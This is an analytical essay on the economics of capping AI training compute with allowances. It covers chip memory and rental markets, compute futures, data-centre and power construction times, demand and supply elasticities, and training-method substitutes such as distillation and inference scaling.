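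Memory also limits which chips can be reassigned. The example model has 200 billion parameters, which take up 400 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so answering a query takes at least five chips, and in practice usually a server of eight. Training also stores corrections and running averages for each parameter. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 3.2 terabytes in total, which would fill 40 H100s before the model had processed any text. Chips that can serve a small model may therefore be of little use for training a large one.

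Software can also tie a job to one type of chip. Code written for Nvidia's chips does not run directly on Google's or Amazon's. Some developers maintain versions of their software for several types of chip. Others would need weeks or months to adapt a large run and check that the new version trained the model equally well.

Service commitments also limit how many chips a developer can reassign. A developer that has sold a fast, reliable service has to keep enough chips for its busiest hours, even if allowances suddenly become cheap and it would like to train more. It can still use some of those chips for training when demand is low. Suppose a developer has 4,000 spare inference chips for eight hours each night. Over 70 days they provide 2.24 million chip-hours, about 7 per cent of what the example run needs. Those hours are useful for experiments, but a single large run would have to stop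 and restart every day.

In *Usage Patterns and the Economics of the Public Cloud*, Kilcioglu, Rao and colleagues (2017) argue for cloud prices that change with demand, because the supply of data centres is fixed in the short run. Such prices could encourage customers to move flexible work to quiet hours, which would free chips for developers that need them during the day. The allowance price alone would not encourage this shift, since an hour of training requires the same number of allowances at noon as at midnight.

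### Raising utilisation

Engineers can get more computing from the same chips by reducing the time the chips spend waiting for data or for each other. Some fixes, such as replacing a faulty chip that slows down a whole run, take days, while others require months of software work.

A developer can also reduce the time its chips sit idle. If better scheduling cuts idle time from 15 per cent to 5 per cent, the developer gains about 12 per cent more working hours. Small experiments are good for filling gaps because they fit on a few chips and can stop when a more urgent job arrives.

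As the previous section's example showed, higher utilisation lets a developer do more training with each chip-hour allowance, but not with each FLOP allowance. Under FLOP allowances, the developer can still use the saved time to serve customers or rent out the chips. Better scheduling increases training only if the developer has allowances for the extra hours.

Large runs also lose time to communication between chips, and this loss gets harder to avoid as a run grows. Adding chips to finish sooner often lowers the share of each chip's peak speed that the developer uses. A developer that rushes to finish before an allowance period ends could therefore use more chip-hours than one that trains more slowly.

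### Renting chips in or out

Renting can move chips to developers that hold allowances without changing the total stock of hardware. In the first section's example, developer B could grow from 50 units to 60 by renting some of the machines that developer A no longer used for training.

Whether a developer can rent its chips out also affects how it responds to the allowance price. Suppose it has a training job worth $2.50 per chip-hour, and the rental price is $2. If it rents the chips by the hour, stopping the job saves the $2 rent as well as the allowance, so it gains by stopping once the allowance price exceeds $0.50 per chip-hour. If it has signed a long contract that bars it from subletting the chips, stopping saves only the allowance, and the price would have to exceed $2.50.

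| Developer's position | What it saves or earns by stopping, apart from the allowance | It stops once the allowance price exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Rents by the hour | $2 | $0.50 |
| Has a long contract and can sublet at the market price | $2 | $0.50 |
| Owns its chips and can earn $1.50 from customers | $1.50 | $1 |
| Has a long contract and no other use for the chips | Nothing | $2.50 |

A long contract can therefore make a developer much less responsive to the allowance price, even if the developer values the training job no more than anyone else does. A regulator could improve the short-run response by making chips easier to sublet, without changing the cap or issuing more allowances.

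Subletting has practical limits. A tenant needs chips in a suitable place, with enough memory and fast enough connections, and both sides have to trust each other's security. Silicon Data, a company that tracks chip prices, found that the performance of rented Nvidia chips can vary by as much as 38 per cent, according to the AI publication Transformer. Carl Anthony of the start-up Symmetric Research told Transformer that specifications alone are a poor guide to a chip's real value, which also depends on things like cooling, networking and software.

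Differences of this size matter most in a large run, because the other chips often wait for the slowest one. A developer that rents 1,000 chips from each of several companies may get much less useful computing than one that rents the same total in a single cluster.

### Keeping older chips in service

When chips become scarce, developers and cloud companies can put off scrapping old ones. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, reaches about a third of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic and draws 400 watts, compared with the H100's 700. If its share of server and cooling power brings the A100's total to 0.8 kilowatts, its electricity costs about 6 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner that has already paid for the chip can profit from quite a low rent, as long as the rent also covers repairs and staff.

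A shortage of power can still lead data centre owners to replace old chips. The power for one H100 could run 1.75 A100s instead, but these would do only about 55 per cent as much computing. An owner whose data centre already uses all the power it can get has good reason to replace its A100s as soon as new chips arrive.

The unit used to measure allowances also affects which chips developers use for training. At the same utilisation, an A100 takes about 3.2 hours to do what an H100 does in one. If allowances were priced at $1.13 per chip-hour, that work would require $1.13 of allowances on the H100 and about $3.58 on the A100, so developers would tend to move old chips to inference and keep new ones for training. FLOP allowances for the same work would cost the same on either chip. Keeping old chips mostly prevents the stock from shrinking, so it helps over months but does little in the first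 few weeks.

### What rental prices show

Judging by rental prices, chips have at times been very scarce. Eugene Cheah's *$2 H100s* (2024) reports that H100s rented for $8 an hour in 2023, if customers could get them at all, and that several marketplaces offered them for less than $2 by October 2024. In January 2026, however, several Chinese cloud companies were considering price increases after Google and Amazon set new rates, according to Feng's *Price rises on the horizon for Chinese cloud firms* (2026). In August the exchange operator CME Group spoke of sharp swings in the price of compute.

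These reports cover different products, so they do not form a single price series. They are consistent with supply being rigid for months and then catching up, since a shortage in 2023 was followed by cheap offers about a year later. But they cannot show how much less compute developers would use if prices rose.

Elasticity is hard to estimate from price and use alone because demand also changes for other reasons. Suppose the price falls from $8 to $2 while use quadruples. If nothing else changed, the elasticity of demand is 1. If new AI products would have doubled use even at $8, the price fall explains only the other doubling, and the elasticity is 0.5. If new products would have quadrupled use by themselves, the elasticity is zero.

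Feng's report illustrates the problem. Feng attributes the pressure on prices both to more AI work, which increases demand, and to the rising price of memory, which makes supply more expensive. To estimate the elasticity, an economist would need a change in supply unrelated to demand, such as a fire at a data centre, and records of how much customers used before and after it.

The price data may also be unreliable. Transformer reports that the largest AI companies build their own data centres or negotiate private contracts, so an index of rents from smaller cloud companies can miss most of the market. A cloud company could also make its chips look more valuable to lenders by reporting a high price for them while secretly giving the customer a discount on storage. The inflated price would also mislead a regulator that used the index to judge how scarce chips were.

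### Compute futures

Several exchanges want to offer futures on chip rents. A future is a contract that fixes a price today for a later date, and those planned for compute settle in cash rather than chips. CME Group (2026) announced its plan with Silicon Data in May. In August it set a launch date of 5 October, subject to regulatory review, for two contracts based on Silicon Data's rental indexes. One covers a month's rent of Nvidia's H100 and the other covers the same for its newer B200.

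Suppose a developer will need one H100 for 30 days next spring and buys a future at $2 an hour. If the index rises to $3, the developer pays $720 more in rent but gains $720 on the contract. If its own rent rises to $3.50 while the index reaches only $3, it is still $360 worse off. This mismatch, which traders call basis risk, could be large for frontier developers because the indexes do not cover their private contracts.

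The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the regulator, has been slow to approve the planned launches. In August it asked for public comments on listing such contracts, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). Two days later, Bautzer (2026) reported in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* that Terry Duffy, CME's chief executive, had questioned the long review when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product.

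CME then missed its planned date because it would not have approval in time (Campbell, *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). By late October the regulator had received more than 100 responses and exchanges were still preparing to launch (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). On 18 November two more exchanges, Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*). Apart from Kalshi's product, there was little sign of a working market that a regulator could consult.

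If trading begins, futures prices could show a regulator when traders expect a shortage to end. A high price for next month and a much lower one for the following year would suggest that they expect new chips to arrive. Developers could also use futures to make their costs more predictable. Xing simulated futures on the price of AI output during a surge in demand and found that they made companies' compute costs 62 to 78 per cent less volatile. That result depends on Xing's assumptions about how prices move. Futures also would not add computing capacity during a shortage.

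### What cloud customers' behaviour suggests

The closest evidence on elasticity comes from ordinary cloud computing, in which companies rent virtual machines (shares of a physical computer that behave like separate computers). *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) cites three estimates. The paper examines whether cryptocurrency mining would use less electricity if miners did useful calculations, which depends on how much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper. The estimates come from *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market* (Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, 2016), *Firm Inertia in the Public Cloud* (Jin, Peng and Wang, 2026) and *Reliability and Pricing in Cloud Computing* (Brand and colleagues, 2025).

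| Study | What it covers | Elasticity of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Amazon's early public cloud, in 2013 | 1.2 |
| Jin, Peng and Wang | Groups of virtual machines | 0.629 to 0.942 on average |
| Brand and colleagues | Spot and on-demand machines | About 0.5 |

With the first section's formula and a $2 rent, these figures would imply an allowance price of $0.41 to $1.13 per chip-hour for a one-fifth cut. Whether frontier developers behave like cloud customers is a larger source of uncertainty than the width of this range.

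Jiang and colleagues found that demand for the public cloud was modestly elastic, while demand for bought and rented servers hardly responded to price. This would make sense if cloud customers could leave more easily. Frontier developers with their own chips may be more like the server buyers. Cloud use was also growing fast in 2013, so the 1.2 estimate could include some growth that would have happened without price cuts.

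In Jin, Peng and Wang's estimates, only one category of large customers had an elasticity slightly above 1. *Sticky Consumers and Cloud Welfare* (Jin, 2026), a talk apparently based on the same research, uses a provider's records of individual customers to study how readily they change products. It deliberately examines an easy change, in which customers could move to another product in the same series, from the same provider and in the same data centre, with minimal fees and engineering work. Many still did not move, which Jin attributes mainly to organisational obstacles rather than money. If companies are this slow to make an easy change, their response in the first weeks of a cap could be well below Jin, Peng and Wang's estimates.

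Brand and colleagues' elasticity comes from a market with two kinds of machine. Customers keep an on-demand machine for as long as they pay, while a spot machine is cheaper but the provider can take it back at short notice. Small experiments can be interrupted like this, but a training run on 20,000 linked chips cannot easily lose a few hundred of them. The elasticity is therefore more informative about flexible work than about a final training run.

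Hull and Sattath point out that none of these studies measures demand for compute in general. None measures demand for frontier training either, so the figures could overstate or understate how much developers would respond to an allowance price. Cloud customers can often avoid a higher price on one product by switching to another, whereas an allowance price applies to all covered training and is harder to avoid. That would make developers less responsive than the figures suggest. But developers can move their chips to inference, which needs no allowance, so they may cut covered training much more readily than they would cut their total use of chips.

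An elasticity measured at today's prices may not hold at much higher ones either. Suppose it is 0.5 at a rent of $2 per chip-hour. To halve training, the full price would have to rise to $8 if the elasticity stayed the same, but only to $4 if demand were linear, which is one of the cases in Hull and Sattath's model.

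## Building new chips, data centres and power supply

Given enough time, developers can also change the stock of hardware. That decision depends on the rental price of chips, not the allowance price. If a developer pays $2 in rent and $1.13 for an allowance, the $1.13 goes to whoever sold the allowance and the chip's owner still earns $2. A high allowance price therefore gives nobody a direct reason to build chips. It may discourage building, because developers that cut their training need fewer chips, which lowers rents.

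Construction determines how many chips are available when a cap on FLOP starts and how long a glut or shortage of chips lasts, but new hardware does not raise the cap.

### From order to use

A factory builds an AI processor's circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, over several months. Meanwhile, a memory company makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips vertically so that the processor can access data faster. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and its memory on a shared base with very fine wiring. Finally, a server company assembles the packaged chips into racks and tests them.

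None of these steps has to wait for the data centre, so the developer can put up the building and arrange its power while they are under way. Manufacturers rarely publish times for individual products, and the figures for the first four stages below are rough.

| Stage | Usual time | What can go on at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 3–4 months | Memory, building, power |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 6 months | Processor wafers, building, power |
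| Advanced packaging | 1–2 months, once both parts are ready | Building, power |
| Server assembly and testing | 1–2 months after packaging | Building, power |
| Building shell | 18–24 months | Chips, power |
| Grid connection | 4 years on average in the US | Chips, building |
| On-site generation | From 8 months to several years | Chips, building |
| Fit-out and commissioning | About 5 months after the roof is on | Little, since it needs everything else |

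The building and grid figures come from Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*, which takes the four-year average from the property company JLL. The five months for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network is Epoch AI's default when estimating opening dates from satellite images.

The chips, building shell and power supply proceed in parallel, so the slowest of them determines the total time. At the top of the ranges, chips take 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 months. If the shell takes 18 months and the grid connection 48, the site opens after 48 + 5 = 53 months. If the developer can instead get on-site power within 12 months, the shell becomes the slowest part and the site opens after 18 + 5 = 23 months. In either case, making the chips in half the time would not open the site any sooner.

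These production times don't include the wait for a production slot, which a new customer may face. If the memory company has no free capacity for 18 months, the chips take 28 months, and the site with its own power opens after 33 months instead of 23.

### Memory

Such a wait is likely for memory. SK Hynix, which earned 58 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) revenue in early 2026, expects the current shortage to last until the end of 2030 (The Korea Times, *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029*, 2026). The company gave the same date in October (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026).

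SK Hynix has an interest in forecasting a shortage, because customers who fear one are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. But its factory schedules make the forecast more believable. The US government finalised its support for the company's Indiana plant in December 2024, and SK Hynix plans to start volume production there in the third quarter of 2029. A packaging plant in South Korea should take only about 20 months to build, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. However, packaging plants need wafers, and the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group says securing more wafers takes at least four to five years.

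SK hynix plans to double its wafer capacity within five years, as James reports in *SK hynix to double memory wafer capacity within five years, chairman says*. That is growth of about 15 per cent a year. Nvidia, one of its main customers, forecasts a 70 per cent rise in revenue for its next financial year.

Memory companies have been moving wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, which can close part of this gap. This raises prices for buyers of computers and phones. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that prices of memory and solid-state drives would rise by 130 per cent in 2026. Diversion lets AI hardware grow faster than total memory production, but only for a while, because wafers already moved to HBM cannot be moved again.

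### Electricity

The wait for a grid connection in the United States was 12 to 18 months in 2022, according to Electrical Contractor. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, has grown from two years to as many as seven. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but has difficulty getting it to them. Part of the difficulty is that lead times for large transformers have grown from months to years, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*.

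Governments can add to the wait at short notice. On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered an audit of all data centres that wanted to join the state's grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid operator, ERCOT, then postponed its study of the first batch of projects. It had planned to tell these projects by spring 2027 how much power they would get (E&E News, *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*). They could take most of the power available until 2032. ERCOT expected the audit to delay 250 to 300 projects by several months (Washington Examiner, *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’*).

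Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, puts the whole Texas queue at 474 gigawatts and says about 90 per cent of the projects are data centres. A regulator should not treat that figure as a forecast of new hardware, because Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that all AI data centres in the United States will need only 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Many of the Texas projects will presumably never be built.

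The audit exempts projects that supply their own power, which gives developers another reason to generate electricity on site. Crusoe, the company that builds OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, got a permit for a 360-megawatt gas plant in six days. But permits can take a year or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin*, and Cleanview describes a New Jersey project that has repeatedly failed to get one.

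Turbines have also been scarce. Cleanview reports waits of up to seven years for the large, efficient kind that grid power stations use, so Crusoe bought smaller ones derived from aircraft engines. The shortage may be easing, since SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints* describes a possible temporary peak in turbine orders and a sharp rise in second-hand turbines for sale.

### Fast and slow projects

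Epoch AI tracks data centre construction through satellite images, permits and company statements. Its pages on four large American sites show how much construction times can vary. Power here means IT power, the electricity used by the computing hardware alone.

| Site | Work began | First large block in use | Time | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | April 2024 | 139 MW, September 2024 | 4 months | 340 MW by July 2025 |
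| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025 | 239 MW, October 2025 | 8 months | 946 MW by June 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 103 MW, September 2025 | 16 months | 824 MW by November 2026 |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | July 2023 | 369 MW, April 2026 | 33 months | 2,263 MW planned for 2028 |

Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, owns the Colossus 1 data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of work to 24 April 2024 and the first 100,000 H100s to 2 September. xAI moved this fast because it put the chips in a disused Electrolux factory instead of building a shell. It also rented portable gas generators instead of waiting for the grid, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. Few sites offer an empty factory of the right size, so four months is closer to a lower limit than to a schedule other developers could plan on.

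Colossus 2 is a better guide to what a developer can do when it builds much of a site from scratch. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) notes that xAI put its gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the site took six months to reach 200 megawatts, compared with about 15 months for large clusters by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. Epoch AI's dates give nearly eight months for Colossus 2, perhaps because Epoch AI starts counting when workers clear the land.

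Abilene looks more typical. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), the first building opened 16 months after work began, and the last two probably opened in early November 2026, after 29 months. Those dates are uncertain by at least a few weeks. Epoch AI estimates that the third and fourth buildings opened in May, but Cleanview, relying on a Crusoe press release, reports that they were still offline in June.

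The first building at Fairwater took twice as long. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) assumes that the next nine will be built at the same time and take two years each on average.

Data centres can also lose capacity after they open. Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of power and cooling problems. Epoch AI's estimate of usable capacity at Colossus 1 fell by about a quarter in September 2025, while xAI was replacing the site's cooling equipment, and recovered in November.

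Averages from finished sites make construction look quicker than it is for a developer starting now. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, studied 138 projects for *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) and found that build times had fallen by five months. That finding applies only to projects that break ground, so it leaves out developers still waiting for power or a permit.

### Why chips keep running when rents fall

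Before buying a chip, a company compares the rent it expects to earn with the chip's full cost, but once it owns the chip, it compares the rent only with the running cost. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 1 cost $53,000 per H100, including each chip's share of the servers and the building. At Colossus 2, newer chips provide the computing power of one H100 for about $32,200.

The table below assumes that hardware lasts four years and works 90 per cent of the time, that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that staff and repairs cost 20 cents per chip-hour. It also assumes that cooling and other losses add 40 per cent to IT power, the default for most companies in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

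| Cost per hour of one H100's computing | H100 at Colossus 1 | Newer chips at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and building | $1.68 | $1.02 |
| Electricity | $0.16 | $0.10 |
| Staff and repairs | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Rent that justifies building | $2.04 | $1.32 |
| Rent that justifies running | $0.36 | $0.30 |

(The calculation leaves out interest, which would raise the cost of building, and the fact that a building outlasts its chips, which would lower it.)

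At the $2 rent used so far, nobody would build another Colossus 1 with H100s, but newer chips would be well worth buying. If a cap pushed chips into inference and the rent fell to $1.33, as in the previous section's example, new chips would only just cover their cost. The H100s at Colossus 1 would earn much less than their owner had hoped, but they would all keep running because $1.33 is still far more than the 36 cents it costs to run them.

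If rents doubled to $4 instead, owners would earn more but could not supply much more computing, because nearly all their chips would already be in use. Extra chips would arrive only after the delays described above.

Retiring old chips does not shrink the stock quickly either, because most AI chips are new. The leading AI supercomputers became 2.5 times as powerful each year between 2019 and 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If the whole stock had grown at that rate, chips more than three years old would provide only about 6 per cent of its computing power. If chips were retired after four years, the stock would lose about that much in the first year after all new orders and deliveries stopped. Owners might keep even those chips, since the four-year life is only an accounting assumption.

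### How far supply responds to price

The supply elasticity is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1 per cent. There appears to be no published estimate of it for AI chips or data centres.

Rapid growth is not evidence of a high elasticity. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, but companies planned much of that growth years ahead. Suppose companies were already going to double the stock from 100 units to 200 within a year when rents unexpectedly rose by 50 per cent. If the stock reached 210 units instead, the higher rent added 5 per cent to supply, so the elasticity is 0.1. Comparing 210 with the original 100 would wrongly give an elasticity of 2.2.

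Construction times at least suggest how the elasticity should change with the period.

| Time after a lasting rise in rents | What developers can add | Likely supply elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | Old chips they would have scrapped, a few earlier deliveries | Close to zero |
| 6 months to 2 years | Chips for sites that already have power | Low |
| 2 to 5 years | New buildings, on-site generation, memory packaging | Moderate, if memory is available |
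| More than 5 years | Memory wafers, grid lines | High |

The response also depends on suppliers' willingness to expand. The three main makers of large gas turbines lost money when an earlier boom ended in the 2000s. Cleanview reports that this time they did not plan to expand production much and preferred to raise prices. When suppliers do this, high rents mostly increase their profits.

Where rents can buy extra capacity, they do it mainly by paying for speed. At $2 an hour, Colossus 2's figures imply that one gigawatt of IT power earns about $16 billion a year after running costs. Crusoe's chief executive puts the cost of its data centres, without chips but with their gas plants, at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, compared with a typical $9–11 billion. The extra $8–10 billion is worth paying if it gets a site open a year sooner. At a rent of $1.33, a year's earnings fall to about $9.5 billion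 and the extra cost is hard to justify. (If Crusoe's gigawatt includes power for cooling, the gain is smaller in both cases.)

Paying more does not always bring capacity online sooner. Cleanview found that Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed one gigawatt in March 2026 using grid power. At that time, the Abilene site had a fifth as much capacity.

### Orders that are already fixed

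A buyer often commits to a purchase long before the chips arrive. Under a take-or-pay contract, it pays for an agreed quantity even if it no longer wants the goods. Each commitment lowers the rent below which the buyer would rather cancel. The figures below use the newer chips from Colossus 2 and an invented cancellation charge.

| Buyer's position | It walks away if it expects rent below |
|---|---|
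| No order yet | $1.32 |
| Has ordered, and would pay 30 per cent to cancel | $1.01 |
| Has to pay in full whatever happens | $0.30 |

A buyer who cancels and pays the 30 per cent charge saves $22,500 of the $32,200. That saving comes to 71 cents for each hour of the chip's working life. Cancelling also avoids running costs of 30 cents an hour, so the buyer gains by keeping the order if rents stay above $1.01 an hour. A cap that reduced rents to $1.25 would stop new orders but leave both existing orders in place.

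Large parts of the supply chain are already under contract. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has contracted to spend over $150 billion with Oracle on two off-grid Stargate sites, in Texas and New Mexico. The Texas site, Shackelford, is planned to have 1,400 megawatts of IT power and cost $53 billion, but none of that power was online in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026).

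A regulator can get some idea of the future stock from the sites under construction. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Fairwater had about 2,350 megawatts between them in early November 2026, and Epoch AI projects 5,700 by 2028. Epoch AI says its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, and the projections also assume construction goes to plan.

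When a company gives up capacity, another can take it, so the stock of chips need not shrink. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene in March 2026, and Microsoft took the capacity. Likewise, Anthropic agreed in May to use the whole of Colossus 1. A cap on training would affect all frontier developers at once, though, so a company that wanted to give up capacity might have to accept a lower rent, perhaps from a company that only runs models for customers.

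### Announcing a cap early

If companies learn of a cap before they place their orders, they can build less. Suppose a regulator announces a cap that will start in two years, and companies expect it to reduce rents from $2 to $1.33. At Colossus 2's costs, an H100's worth of computing would earn about $13,400 a year after running costs before the cap and $8,100 afterwards.

Hardware that starts running on the day of the announcement operates for two years at each rate and earns $43,000, well above its $32,200 cost. Hardware that arrives on the day the cap starts earns about $32,500, which barely covers its cost even before interest. The announcement therefore makes late deliveries much less attractive but has little effect on early ones. Some companies would pay extra to get their chips sooner, but the memory shortage would limit how many could do so.

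How much orders change also depends on whether companies believe the announcement. If a company thinks the cap has only an even chance of ever starting, the chip that arrives on that day again has expected earnings of $43,000, and the company is likely to order it.

If companies get six months' notice of the cap, most of the chips for its first year are already on order, so the industry starts with more hardware than it would have chosen and the allowance price is higher. Three years' notice gives companies time to plan smaller sites, but it also lets them train as much as they like until the cap starts, and they have good reason to bring forward any large run that would need allowances later.

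A cap on production, like the one in Plan A, would create a stronger rush to build. Hardware that a company finished before the start date would need no permit, and it would become more valuable once permits made new hardware expensive. In the same example, if companies expected rents to rise from $2 to $3 after the start date, a chip finished on the start date would earn $85,000 over four years instead of $54,000. Companies would try to build as much as possible during the notice period, so a regulator would want that period to be shorter than the time it takes to build a data centre.

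## Changing how models are trained

Developers can also respond to an allowance price by changing their training methods so that each model uses less of the computing that requires an allowance. They can do this without waiting for new hardware. The times below are rough estimates based on the steps involved.

| Change | Earliest effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, less training text | Next run, in weeks or months | Every answer costs more to produce |
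| More compute at inference | Days or weeks | The cost recurs with every query |
| Distillation | Weeks or months, once a teacher model exists | The student is usually weaker than its teacher |
| Better algorithms and data | Months for known methods, years for new ones | Testing new methods also takes compute |
| More researcher effort per experiment | Months to hire and train staff | Nobody knows how far it can replace compute |

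### Model size and training length

A developer can spend the same training compute on a large model that reads little text or on a smaller one that reads more. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, give the standard formula for a model's prediction error:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no amount of training removes. Researchers fit the other constants to real training runs. In 2022, such work on a model called Chinchilla led to the rule of thumb that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a given amount of training compute.

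Many developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They accept a higher training cost to get a small model that is cheaper to run, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The example run from earlier sections uses 200 tokens per parameter, with 200 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens.

Training a small model for longer therefore uses more allowances, so a price on training pushes developers toward larger models trained on less data. Suppose α and β are both 0.35 and the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would have almost the same error as the example model, but would take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train instead of 4.8 × 10²⁵, over a third less.

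However, the larger model needs 2.5 times as much compute for each token it processes for customers, an extra 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP. After 30 trillion tokens, the extra inference compute cancels out the training saving. If training also needs an allowance at $1.13 per chip-hour on top of the $2 rent, the financial break-even point rises to 47 trillion tokens.

That is still not many tokens for a popular model. At the volumes Bornstein and Bedi use for OpenAI, 2.5 billion prompts a day and about 750 tokens per prompt and answer, customers would reach 47 trillion tokens in 25 days. Even at an allowance price of $16.63, the break-even point would come after about five months. A developer might switch to larger, briefly trained models for internal or specialised work, but it would have little reason to do so for its main product.

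### More compute at inference

A developer can also train a weaker model and use more compute to answer each question, by having the model reason for longer or make several attempts. If the model already supports this, the change takes days.

Roberts and colleagues studied repeated attempts using 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They fixed both the training budget and the inference budget, so a smaller model could make more attempts. For example, a model with 7 billion parameters can make ten attempts with the compute that a model with 70 billion uses for one. The best model was much smaller, and trained for much longer, than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

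The comparison behind this result holds training compute constant, so a developer would save allowances only if it used the improvement to do a smaller training run instead of getting a better model. The scoring counts a question as solved if any attempt is right. That suits programming, where software can test each answer, but it overstates the benefit when nobody can tell which answer is correct.

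Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of how training compute and inference compute trade off when AI systems do research. Two of their figures together imply that 1 to 2 per cent more inference compute can make up for 1 per cent less training compute. They warn that the underlying estimate is out of date and combines studies of different tasks and models.

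At that rate, a developer that cut training compute by a fifth would need 24 to 55 per cent more inference compute to get the same results. If it had been using 50 units for training and 50 for inference, the cut would free 10 units, but inference would need another 12 to 27. While the hardware stock is fixed, the developer could therefore make this switch for only some of its customers.

### Distillation

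Training the distilled model in the earlier example took 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 11 per cent of the compute in the example run. A developer that already has a strong model can therefore replace its cheaper products with few allowances.

Distillation still requires a strong model to learn from, so it does much less to reduce the compute needed for a new frontier model. The exception is a developer that distills a rival's model, because it needs no allowances to train that model. The rival may not know that the queries are for training. An allowance price would make such copying more attractive.

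### Better algorithms and data

Training methods improve every year, so reaching a given level of ability takes less compute each year. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates of this reduction that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The last column below shows how long progress at each rate would take to offset a one-fifth cut in compute.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to offset a one-fifth cut |
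|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 2.9 months |
| Pretraining in general | 3-fold | 2.4 months |
| All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 2.1 months |
| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 1.2 months |

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates of this rate and gets about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The most heavily used of the four concerns inference rather than training. He finds that published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, more than for any other quantity in his model of AI research.

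None of these rates measures a response to price. Methods improved this fast while compute was getting cheaper, and they would presumably keep improving without allowances. As with data centres, only progress beyond the existing trend would count as a response, and nobody appears to have estimated it.

A cap could even slow algorithmic progress. Developers test new methods in experiments, which would also need allowances if the cap covered them. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms have historically depended on growing compute. The estimates above also suggest that efficiency improves faster at frontier scale than in small models, so developers confined to smaller runs might gain less.

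Developers already use some of the easiest improvements. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. A developer that has made both changes cannot make them again when the allowance price rises.

### A demand curve derived from Bornstein and Bedi's model

Bornstein and Bedi wrote a simple model of a company that decides how much inference to do in a year. The same mathematics gives a demand curve for training. Let x be the FLOP a developer uses, a the ordinary cost of each FLOP and b the allowance price. The developer chooses x to make this total as small as possible:

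x^(−k) + (a + b)x

The first term stands for the model's error, which falls as compute increases, and k sets how fast it falls. The second term is the bill. The total is lowest where one more FLOP reduces the error by exactly what it adds to the bill:

k · x^(−(k+1)) = a + b

Solving for x gives

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

A 1 per cent rise in the full price, a + b, therefore reduces use by about 1/(k+1) per cent. With k = 0.05, a value close to early scaling-law estimates, this elasticity of demand is 0.95, and doubling the full price cuts use by 1 − 2^(−0.95), or 48 per cent.

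| k | Elasticity | Cut in use when the full price doubles | Allowance price for a one-fifth cut, at $2 rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 48% | $0.53 |
| 0.35 | 0.74 | 40% | $0.70 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 29% | $1.13 |
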